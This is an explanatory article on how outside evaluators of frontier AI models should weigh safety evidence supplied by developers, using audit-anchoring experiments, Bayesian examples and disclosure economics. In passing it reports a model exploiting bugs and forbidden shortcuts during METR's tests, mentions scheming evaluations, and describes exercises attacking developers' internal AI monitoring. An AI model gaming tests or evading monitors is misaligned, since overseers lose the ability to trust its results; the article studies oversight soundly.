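# How Sceptical Outside Evaluators Are of the Safety Evidence AI Developers Supply

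## What AI developers give outside evaluators and what evaluators do with it

Outside evaluators test AI models and review safety claims about them, without working for the companies that built them. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a release, the developer normally runs its own tests, for example of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or act against the wishes of the people running it. The developer then publishes the results and its judgement of the risk. Outside evaluators exist because the developer has a commercial interest in that judgement.

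Most of what an outside evaluator knows about a model comes from the company that developed it. Evaluators use the model through the developer's own interface, and the developer often supplies its own test scores and explanations too. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how far such material sways AI evaluators. Researchers have run many such experiments on financial auditors, who work in a similar position, so most of the available evidence is about them.

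### Who the evaluators are and what reaches them

Four outside evaluators come up repeatedly, and OpenAI named all of them among its outside testers in an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. METR, a non-profit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, tests what models can do on their own over long tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues some aim while hiding it from its operators. The other two, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, are government bodies.

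In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access any ordinary user has. Evaluators need the developer's agreement to get earlier or deeper access. Of the fifteen model evaluations that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

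An outside evaluator is therefore not necessarily an independent one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluators independent only if they can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence, and have the means to repeat their tests and keep evaluating over time. By this definition, an organisation that publishes freely is still not independent if it cannot rerun a test after the developer ends its access.

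The most public document an evaluator gets is the system card, the developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the claim that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. A reader who accepts this comparison as evidence about Opus 5 also accepts Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.

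Evaluators under contract see more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that for GPT-5 they received early versions of the model, "select evaluation results", versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was also sending evaluators guidance on how to get the best performance from its models. Evaluators need that guidance because a badly arranged test makes a capable model look weak, but the guidance also gives the developer some influence over the test's design.

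Access widened further during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Updates* also record two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which outside staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems and found new vulnerabilities.

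Much of the other evidence developers supply consists of written or spoken statements, including internal documents, interviews with staff, written answers and assurances. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, mention that OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. Such an assurance has some value, because a false one could later embarrass the company, but METR could not have established the same thing through its own testing.

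### Three jobs, and what each takes on trust

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, sorts outside work by purpose. "Confirmation" means examining the developer's tests and reasoning. "Robustness" means testing the model by methods the assessor chooses. "Supplementation" means lending the developer expertise it lacks, for example in biosecurity, and rarely involves judging its claims. Confirmation combines two jobs that depend on the developer in different ways: checking how it ran its tests and reviewing its written argument. It helps to treat these as separate jobs, alongside a third, building an independent case.

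An evaluator can check a developer's tests by rerunning them with the same prompts and scoring, or by studying their design for flaws, which the Forum calls a methodology review. METR did a methodology review in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish for anyone to download. OpenAI reported that the model in its default form stayed below the company's thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. That left open whether someone with bad intentions could retrain the model to exceed those thresholds.

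METR (2025) reports that OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and test transcripts from a different model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight, probably because METR scored one as only partly addressed. That recommendation asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds, registered in advance, but did not tell METR what they were, so METR could not say whether any result crossed them. The review did apparently improve the measurement. After METR asked for more checks on one biology test, OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all the models.

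Reviewing a written argument is more like peer review. The developer sets out a claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them, and the reviewer looks for weak steps. The Forum's report lists common ones, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or citing only favourable data. It also acknowledges that documents describe how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they actually work. When METR reviewed part of a 2026 Anthropic risk report (a developer's written argument that a stated risk is low or acceptable), the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Such answers make a review better informed, but they come from the same company as the argument.

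Building an independent case should depend least on the developer, and probably does. Even so, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 relied partly on OpenAI's figures. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. In its tests the model exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up, so the estimate depended on how those runs were scored. METR (2026) puts the time horizon at about 11 hours if they count as failures (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours if they are excluded (interval 13 to 11,400).

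METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied partly on OpenAI's numbers. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI". METR was open about this, and the conclusion may well be right.

### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then propose three levels.

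| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it and read the outputs and chain of thought; use versions without safety training; switch safety filters on and off | Assertions about the test runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also retrain it on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities behind its word choices | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
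| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal states | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

For trust, the information column matters at least as much as access to the model itself. Evaluators are told about the developer's tests at AL1, but they see the full record only at AL3. Discussion of access tends to focus on the model because looking inside it can uncover behaviour that questions and answers miss. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

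Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, an engagement of a few weeks, auditors take the company's statements "largely at face value". At AAL-2 they spend months, repeat a sample of the internal tests and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, which should expose a company that reported only its favourable results. They still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit would hold up against a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1 and judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Their statements about what each level would detect are expert judgement, and no one has tested them by planting a fault to see which level finds it.

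The European Union has partly made access an obligation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. A developer that signs must submit a report on a model's safety and security before releasing it, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists external evaluations among the report's contents. Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test the model. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says a developer is exempt if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often, because few organisations can do the work, according to the Forum's report.

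The Code requires that evaluators get "appropriate" access, which leaves much open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1, and under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. By comparison, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the protocols or scope of outside assessments, or on what should happen to the results.

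### Provenance, anchoring and scepticism

Three terms from the study of evidence and judgement run through everything that follows.

The provenance of a piece of evidence is who produced it, who selected it and who handled it. It is often mixed. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts devised the attack that broke through them, but OpenAI had supplied the malicious requests they tried it on. A careful reader would want to know where both the attack and the requests came from before deciding how far the result generalises.

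Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate too far towards it. Suppose an evaluator reads in a system card that a model solves 20% of some set of hacking tasks, and then has to estimate the true figure from a handful of ambiguous runs. Anchoring would leave that estimate closer to 20% than the runs and the card together justify. The evaluator should still give the developer's figure some weight, because it is usually evidence. In the GPT-5.6 Sol case, METR used OpenAI's scores deliberately and said so. Outsiders can't tell whether those scores moved METR's judgement by the right amount or by too much, so the controlled experiments on auditors are useful.

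Professional scepticism is the auditor's duty to question evidence and stay alert to signs of error, bias or fraud. Auditing standards require it, and inspectors in many countries often name a lack of it as a root cause of poor audits. Yet Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory*, found no agreement on what it is. They propose that it has two components. One is a mindset, or way of thinking, which includes whether the auditor looks for evidence against a claim as well as for it, notices inconsistencies, and holds off deciding. The other is an attitude, made up of beliefs and feelings about a particular target, which in an audit means management's assertions or the evidence behind them. For example, an auditor may believe the risk of a misstatement is high, or may just feel uneasy. Each affects the other, because close reading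 changes how risky a claim seems, and unease prompts closer reading.

Researchers commonly count an auditor as sceptical if he or she rates the risk higher or asks for more evidence, but Nolder and Kadous warn that pushing auditors to ask for more can raise the cost of an audit without making it better. In AI evaluation too, a reviewer's attitude towards developers could easily differ from how critically he or she examines their evidence. A reviewer who distrusts AI companies on principle might still go through a system card in the developer's order without asking which tests are missing, while one who likes the developer's staff might quickly notice a missing test.

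Nolder and Kadous also attribute scepticism more to the situation than to character. Agreement with a questionnaire item like "I think that learning is exciting" is a poor guide to what someone will do with a particular file. If they are right, how the work is arranged (what evaluators receive first, what the task demands) deserves as much attention as who does it. Their paper is theoretical, however, and proposes measures for others to use rather than reporting results.

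### Why the evidence comes from financial audit

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor judges those accounts using the company's records, explanations from its staff and formal statements from its managers. An outside evaluator with a risk report and a list of questions for the developer is in much the same position. Brundage and colleagues compared AI assessment with aviation, food safety, penetration testing and other fields, and thought financial audit offered perhaps the richest analogies, including cautionary ones such as Enron and Wirecard, which both had auditors.

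Audit also has a long record of research on reviewers' judgement, which the other fields mostly lack. Experimenters can give two groups of working auditors the same file, show the client's figure to only one group, and compare the answers. They can also plant an error and count how many auditors find it. Regulators inspect finished audits and leave records of their inspections.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position than financial auditors in two ways. Accounting rules define a correct figure, within a range, but no comparable rule defines when a model is too dangerous to release, so evaluators have less to check the developer's number against. Auditors also usually work under a legal mandate, while AI evaluators work mostly by invitation. However, an AI evaluator with access to the model can at least try to reproduce the developer's result, whereas an auditor cannot rerun the company's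 financial year to see whether the profit comes out the same.

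## How far supplied evidence should change an evaluator's mind

An evaluator can trust a developer's results too much or too little, but neither is clearly a bias until someone has said how much trust is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief, gives the right amount, at least in simple cases.

### What one result is worth

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a model is dangerous are the chance that it is, divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When new evidence arrives:

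new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the model is dangerous, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is not. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the evaluator's mind, however reassuring it sounds.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model exceeds some danger threshold, such as one for help with cyberattacks. The developer has a test that returns "below" 90% of the time when the model is below the threshold and 20% of the time when it is above. The developer runs the test once and reports "below". The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, so the odds that the model exceeds the threshold fall from 0.25 to about 0.056, a probability of about 5%.

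An evaluator who dismissed this result because it came from the developer would be making a mistake. But the 5% depends on the test's error rate and on whether the developer would have passed on an "above" result, and the evaluator often can't check either. If the developer set the test up so badly that it reports "below" for 60% of models that are really above, the chance falls only to about 14%.

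### What a selected result is worth

If the developer instead ran five independent tests of the original quality and passed on one favourable result without mentioning the rest, the evaluator would read the same sentence but learn only that at least one of the five tests came out "below". The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, for a model above the threshold and 1 − 0.1⁵, or practically 100%, for a model below it. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.67, and the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is still about 14%.

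| Tests the developer ran | What reaches the evaluator | Chance that the model is above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result, whichever way it came out: "below" | 5% |
| 2 | One favourable result | 8% |
| 5 | One favourable result | 14% |
| 10 | One favourable result | 18% |
| 5 | All the results: five "below" | Under 0.02% |
| 5 | All the results: three "below", two "above" | 15% |
| 5 | All the results: one "below", four "above" | 99.6% |

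A favourable result means less the more tests the developer had to choose from, and the chance moves back towards 20%. The last three rows show how much the missing results could matter. A developer could truthfully report a single "below" in all three cases, although the model is almost certainly dangerous in one of them. Finding out how many tests there were, and how the others went, is usually more useful than seeing another favourable result.

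The table overstates the strength of five "below" results out of five, because real tests are rarely independent. If one team built all five tests and the same weakness in the set-up makes the model look less capable in each, five "below" results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows how selective reporting can raise scores. It scores models by asking users to vote between two answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers then submitted several private versions to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the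 versions were identical, because the scores are noisy and each extra version is another chance at a high one. Although the Arena measures popularity rather than danger, the same statistical effect would apply if a developer ran several tests for danger and reported only the lowest score.

Evaluators seldom know whether a developer has selected which results to report. An evaluator who thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one test and been ready to report any result, or to have run five and picked one to report, should put the chance of danger at about 10%. If letting a dangerous model through is ten times as bad as holding up a safe one, the evaluator should object whenever that chance exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. Allowing for selection can therefore change the decision, because the model passes at 5% but not at 10% or 14%.

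### Why silence should count against the developer

In the early 1980s economists worked out what a buyer should conclude when a seller says less than they know. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined boxes that hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but can be as vague as they like. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Sellers can foresee this, so they do best to state the true number.

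Economists use the term "unravelling" for a process in which sellers disclose one after another. The seller with the best product discloses to stand out. The second-best seller is then the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal but not misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only what is unfavourable, and the salesman responds by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few results. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. A reader could make the same assumption about results left out of a system card's highlights.

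Both models assume that the buyer can check a great deal. Grossman's seller makes statements that anyone can verify afterwards at almost no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. A developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate is probably closer to the doctor's. In the version of Milgrom's model that leads to full disclosure, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested, but did not study, the case where the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data there are. Outside evaluators of AI models are mostly in that position.

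Silence is also weaker evidence of bad news if the discloser may have had nothing to say. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can keep quiet about forecasts that would move their share price because investors can't tell whether a manager is hiding bad news or has no news. In the earlier example, if everyone knows that the developer ran the test once and would publish only a "below", publishing nothing raises the chance that the model is above the threshold from 20% to 67%. If there was only an even chance that the developer ran the test, the same silence raises it to 29%. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot from a truthful answer to "Did you run this test?", even if the developer won't give the score.

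Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review many other ways in which unravelling fails. Several could easily apply to AI developers:

- Disclosure has costs. A developer may have a good reason to withhold the details of an attack that broke its safeguards, so a gap in the record isn't always a bad sign.
- Readers may not notice what is missing, or may draw naive conclusions from it. Restaurants, for example, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until the law made them.
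- A duty to disclose can discourage testing. A drug company that has to publish every finding on side effects might study side effects less. A rule that AI developers must publish all their results could have the same effect unless it also says which tests they must run.
- Bad news may hurt the whole industry. Cigarette makers all had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, including those whose cigarettes were less harmful.
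- Companies can shop for a certifier. If a company can approach several and publish only the best rating, published ratings will be too favourable even when each certifier is unbiased. This is the five-test problem with evaluators in place of tests.

A developer may also be unsure what its audience wants to see. A high score on hacking tasks could alarm a regulator but attract a customer. *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives the example of a politician who doesn't know whether voters would prefer tax returns that show a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which would excuse a small tax bill. This uncertainty alone doesn't stop the unravelling, because the politician can still work out which figures voters would like best on average. Silence becomes attractive if the politician also dislikes risk.

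The economic models also assume a penalty that AI evaluators lack. Grossman's buyer punishes vagueness by paying less, but an AI evaluator isn't buying anything and often works at the developer's invitation, so the main penalty available is an unfavourable published report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access "without adequate justification", as standards for financial auditors already provide. They also list ways to detect omissions, including random sampling of logs, protected channels for whistleblowers, and records of computing use that would reveal a model unknown to the auditors.

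*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a milder remedy. It concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively, but argues that doing so is harder if the model card has to agree with the developer's usage policy and licence. That requirement would catch a careless company, but a careful one could still leave the same test out of all three documents. The paper's other suggestion, third-party audits, therefore looks more promising.

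### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Auditing researchers distinguish neutral auditors, who start with no assumption about whether managers are honest, from auditors with presumptive doubt, who assume some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise. In a 2009 review of research on professional scepticism, Nelson leaned towards presumptive doubt and counted auditors as more sceptical when they saw a higher risk of error in the same information.

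Neutrality is stricter than it sounds, because assuming that the developer did not select its results is already a form of trust. In the example, the evaluator who makes that assumption arrives at 5%. The one who gives selection an even chance arrives at 10% and is closer to neutral. Presumptive doubt would take the figure to 14% or more, but not above 20%. If the developer would have found some way to report "below" whatever happened, the report is worthless and the chance goes back to 20%. An evaluator who is more worried after reading a favourable result needs some extra reason, for example that developers only publish that sort of result when they have something to hide.

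People find it hard to stay neutral. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies in which people without special training judged whether statements were true. They were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Reviewing a technical document over three weeks is a very different task, so the exact figures won't carry over. But an evaluator who means to be neutral could still drift into trust in the same way, especially after weeks of friendly contact with the developer's staff.

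Doubting a developer's evidence by default takes time and money. An evaluator with three weeks who spends two of them rechecking sound results has one week left for questions the developer never asked. Such doubt can also discourage disclosure, because a developer gains nothing from publishing its full record if evaluators discount it as heavily as a partial one. Evaluators should probably focus their doubt on particular weaknesses, such as an unknown number of tests, and drop it when the developer removes the weakness.

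### Suspecting more and discriminating better

An evaluator who becomes more suspicious will catch more bad claims but also object to more good ones, and may be no better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study lie detection, separates how suspicious an evaluator is from how well they distinguish good claims from bad.

Suppose an evaluator reviews a set of claims, some flawed and some sound. Objecting to a flawed claim is a hit. Objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, which had people judge videos of liars and truth-tellers, gives the usual formulas:

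sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how well someone tells flawed claims from sound ones, and is zero if they can't tell them apart at all. The criterion measures their general tendency to accept or object, and is positive if they lean towards accepting.

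Suppose an evaluator objects to 50% of flawed claims and 16% of sound ones, which gives her a sensitivity of about 1 and a criterion of about 0.5. Her manager tells her to be more sceptical, and she starts objecting to 84% of flawed claims and 50% of sound ones. She catches many more errors, but her sensitivity is still about 1, and only her criterion has changed, to about −0.5. A colleague who objects to 84% of flawed claims and 16% of sound ones has a sensitivity of about 2, and is better at telling the two apart. By the same formulas, the people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis had a sensitivity of only about 0.2.

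Nolder and Kadous describe risk ratings and requests for evidence as common measures of scepticism. Both could rise just because a reviewer has become readier to object, so they would not show whether the reviewer has become better at telling sound evidence from flawed evidence. A study that gives reviewers only files with seeded errors (mistakes placed there on purpose) has a similar problem. It records how often reviewers catch errors but not how often they object to sound files, so a reviewer who objects to everything gets the best score.

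Counting correct answers doesn't solve this. *Deceptively simple* explains that when truths and lies come in unequal numbers, the percentage correct reflects both skill and a general tendency to believe. If only 10 of 100 claims are flawed, the evaluator above is right about 81% of the time before the manager's instruction and 53% afterwards. Someone who accepts every claim without reading it is right 90% of the time.

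A suspicious criterion can still be right. If missing a dangerous model is far worse than delaying a safe one, evaluators should object readily and accept the false alarms. This is the best argument for presumptive doubt. But to make fewer errors of both kinds, evaluators need better evidence or more skill at reading it.

### Which evidence deserves more weight

Auditors have written rules about what makes evidence reliable. In the United States they come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of listed companies. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence from inside it, evidence the auditor obtained directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents above copies. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over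 it. (Experimenters have measured how strongly auditors react to a source's reliability in practice.)

Several of the more specific auditing rules address the problems described above. Auditors who use a company's own information should test whether it is complete as well as accurate, or test the company's controls over both. The evaluator with one favourable result out of five lacks complete information. Auditors may examine items picked for a particular feature, but they can't generalise from those items to the rest. For the same reason, an evaluator can't generalise from a handful of transcripts that a developer chose to share. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to establish whether a control works. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, as with the five tests that share a flaw.

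A new rule covers electronic information that a company received from someone else and then gave to its auditor (PCAOB, 2025). For audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. An AI evaluator would need to ask the same questions about an outside biosecurity contractor's report received through the developer. The PCAOB also wants more persuasive evidence when a company can significantly affect the judgement of a specialist whose work it supplies.

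No comparable standard exists for AI evaluators that ranks evidence in this much detail, but the auditors' rules suggest a rough order, from most to least reliable:

1. Results from tests that the evaluator designed and ran on the model the developer is releasing.
2. Results from the developer's tests that the evaluator reran.
3. Results that another outside body sent directly to the evaluator.
4. Results from an outside body that came through the developer, once the evaluator has confirmed with that body that they are complete and unaltered.
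5. The developer's full test records, once the evaluator has checked them for gaps.
6. Results or transcripts that the developer selected.
7. The developer's answers and assurances, with nothing to back them up.

The order holds only if the work is equally good. An evaluator who has a few days and little experience with a model may run a test that misses 60% of dangerous models, while the developer's version misses 20%. An honest result from the developer would then be better evidence. In the example, it would leave a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, compared with 14% for the evaluator's result. Outsiders are more likely to be honest but often less skilled, so their reports should say how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities.

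### What each assurance level leaves to trust

The AI Assurance Levels are meant to show how far to trust a whole assessment, which ranking single items of evidence doesn't do. Brundage and colleagues list what an audit could miss at each level. They also give cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Rough cost | What the audit should expose | What the reader still takes on trust |
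|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | The company's statements are true, its practice matches its documents, and there are no undisclosed models |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Sloppy safety work; selection of favourable results | The parts that auditors sampled are typical of the rest, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
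| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major training runs that the company didn't disclose | The monitoring systems work as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

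The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for selective reporting. The sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit is that three weeks of testing found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Like the "below" result in the earlier example, this is a single result from a test whose miss rate the reader doesn't know. The sample conclusion for an AAL-2 audit is that the auditors independently reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. The auditors would also have seen samples of the testing logs, so they would have some idea how many tests there were.

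Which audit is enough depends partly on how sceptical the reader is. Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party, one who believes the company would exploit any opportunity to deceive, still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. No audit available in 2026 would be enough for such a reader. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both only with significant investment.

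An overall level can also hide weak evidence for a particular claim. At the lower levels, for example, auditors will probably have to accept the company's word about how it used its computing power, even if they test the model itself thoroughly. A reader concerned about secret training runs would learn little from such an audit.

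## Experiments on auditors who see the client's figure first

Auditors often check a company's figure by estimating it themselves, which they call an analytical procedure. For example, an auditor might predict this year's gross profit from earlier years' sales and margins, then compare the prediction with the company's accounts. The auditor can accept the company's figure if the two are close, but has to find out why if they are far apart. The procedure works only if the estimate is independent, because an auditor who moves the estimate towards the company's figure is partly checking that figure against itself.

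Auditors usually have the company's unaudited figures before they make an estimate. Researchers have been running experiments since the early 1980s to measure what difference this makes.

### The first studies

*Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing* (Joyce and Biddle, 1981) tested whether auditors revise their beliefs as probability theory requires, or start from whatever number is available and adjust it. In one problem, auditors first said whether serious fraud by top executives occurs in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies that the largest accounting firms audit, and then estimated how common it is. Other auditors got the same question with 200 in place of 10, and their estimates were on average more than twice as high, even though the experimenters had made up both numbers and neither was evidence about fraud.

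A company's own figure is usually evidence, which makes its influence harder to judge. *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) reviews five studies from 1982 to 1999, the earliest of which, by Kinney and Uecker, also tested a remedy. In all five, auditors who had seen the company's unaudited figure made estimates that leaned towards it. More information about earlier years didn't seem to prevent this. *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement* (Presutti, 1995) found that the previous year's results did seem to weaken the anchor's effect in a different task, estimating an error rate from a sample.

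Three of the early studies also counted how often auditors asked for more information. Those who had seen the company's figure asked about as often as those who hadn't, so a supervisor who judged scepticism by the number of requests would have missed the problem. The experimenters never supplied the extra information, so nobody knew whether it would have helped the auditors overcome the figure's influence.

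### Fifty-nine auditors and a $1 million error

Pike and colleagues recruited senior auditors at a training session of one of the four largest accounting firms. Fifty-nine auditors, with an average of four years' experience, completed the task. All read about a manufacturing company and received its audited accounts for the previous three years. Thirty-one, picked at random, also received the current year's unaudited accounts, which showed gross profit of $20.026 million, up about 15% on the year before. The other 28 had to estimate the current year's gross profit without seeing those unaudited accounts.

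The correct figure was $19.026 million. The company's figure was $1 million higher because its managers had not updated their standard costs (the planned cost of each product) to match actual costs. Pike and colleagues calculated that an auditor who projected earlier trends would expect a figure between $18 million and $18.8 million.

Once the estimates were in, all the auditors received the current-year accounts and learned that the audit manager considered the rise in gross profit significant and wanted it investigated. They then received five possible explanations. Two were innocent: cheaper raw materials and a shift in sales towards more profitable products. The other three were errors: purchases recorded in the wrong period, out-of-date standard costs, and misallocated administrative costs. The auditors rated how likely each explanation was, read the results of one audit test for each,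 ranked the tests by relevance, and picked the explanation they thought best.

| | Saw the company's figures before estimating (31 auditors) | Estimated without them (28 auditors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of gross profit | $19.736 million | $18.091 million |
| First rating of the company's figure (1 = misstated, 10 = reasonable) | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Average likelihood given to innocent explanations (1 to 10) | 6.6 | 5.8 |
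| Average likelihood given to errors (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Ranked the test for the true cause as most relevant | 6 (19%) | 16 (57%) |
| Picked the true cause | 4 (12.9%) | 15 (53.6%) |
| Final rating of the company's figure (1 to 10) | 6.2 | 5.1 |

### How far the figure pulled the estimates

An anchoring index expresses the pull of a number as a fraction of the distance it could have moved people. Here the distance runs from the average estimate of the auditors who hadn't seen the company's figure to the figure itself:

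anchoring index = (19.736 − 18.091) / (20.026 − 18.091) = 1.645 / 1.935 ≈ 0.85

An index of 0 means the figure had no effect, and an index of 1 means auditors on average adopted it. The estimate of 0.85 is imprecise because there were so few auditors. The standard deviations that Pike and colleagues report give a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.1.

The average also makes the estimates look closer to the company's figure than they were, because some auditors who had seen the figure estimated above it. Individual estimates by auditors who had seen the figure were on average $780,000 above or below it, compared with $1.935 million for those who hadn't. By that measure, the gap was about 60% smaller among auditors who had seen the figure, rather than 85%.

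Some of the shift in the auditors' estimates may have been reasonable. Those who saw the current-year accounts saw all of them, presumably including sales, and the planted error was in costs. If sales had grown faster than in earlier years, applying the usual margin to them would have justified a higher estimate. The index therefore measures the effect of seeing the whole set of accounts, and the effect of the gross profit figure alone could be smaller.

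The best estimate turned out to lie 48% of the way from $18.091 million to the company's figure, so auditors who moved 85% of the way went too far. That was too far only because this file contained an error. In a file without one, moving all the way would have given the right answer. Whether 85% is too far in general depends on how often companies' figures are wrong, and by how much.

### Why the lower estimates helped

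The auditors who hadn't seen the company's figure were, on average, no closer to the truth. Their average estimate was $935,000 too low, while the average among those who had seen it was $710,000 too high. The auditors who hadn't seen the figure agreed more with one another, though, so their typical individual error was if anything a little smaller (a root mean square of about $1.2 million, against $1.4 million for the others).

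More than half of the auditors who did not see the client's figure first picked the true cause of the error, compared with about one in eight of those who did see it first. The difference is 41 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 63. Picking at random from the five explanations would be right 20% of the time, so the auditors who saw the figure first did no better than guessing.

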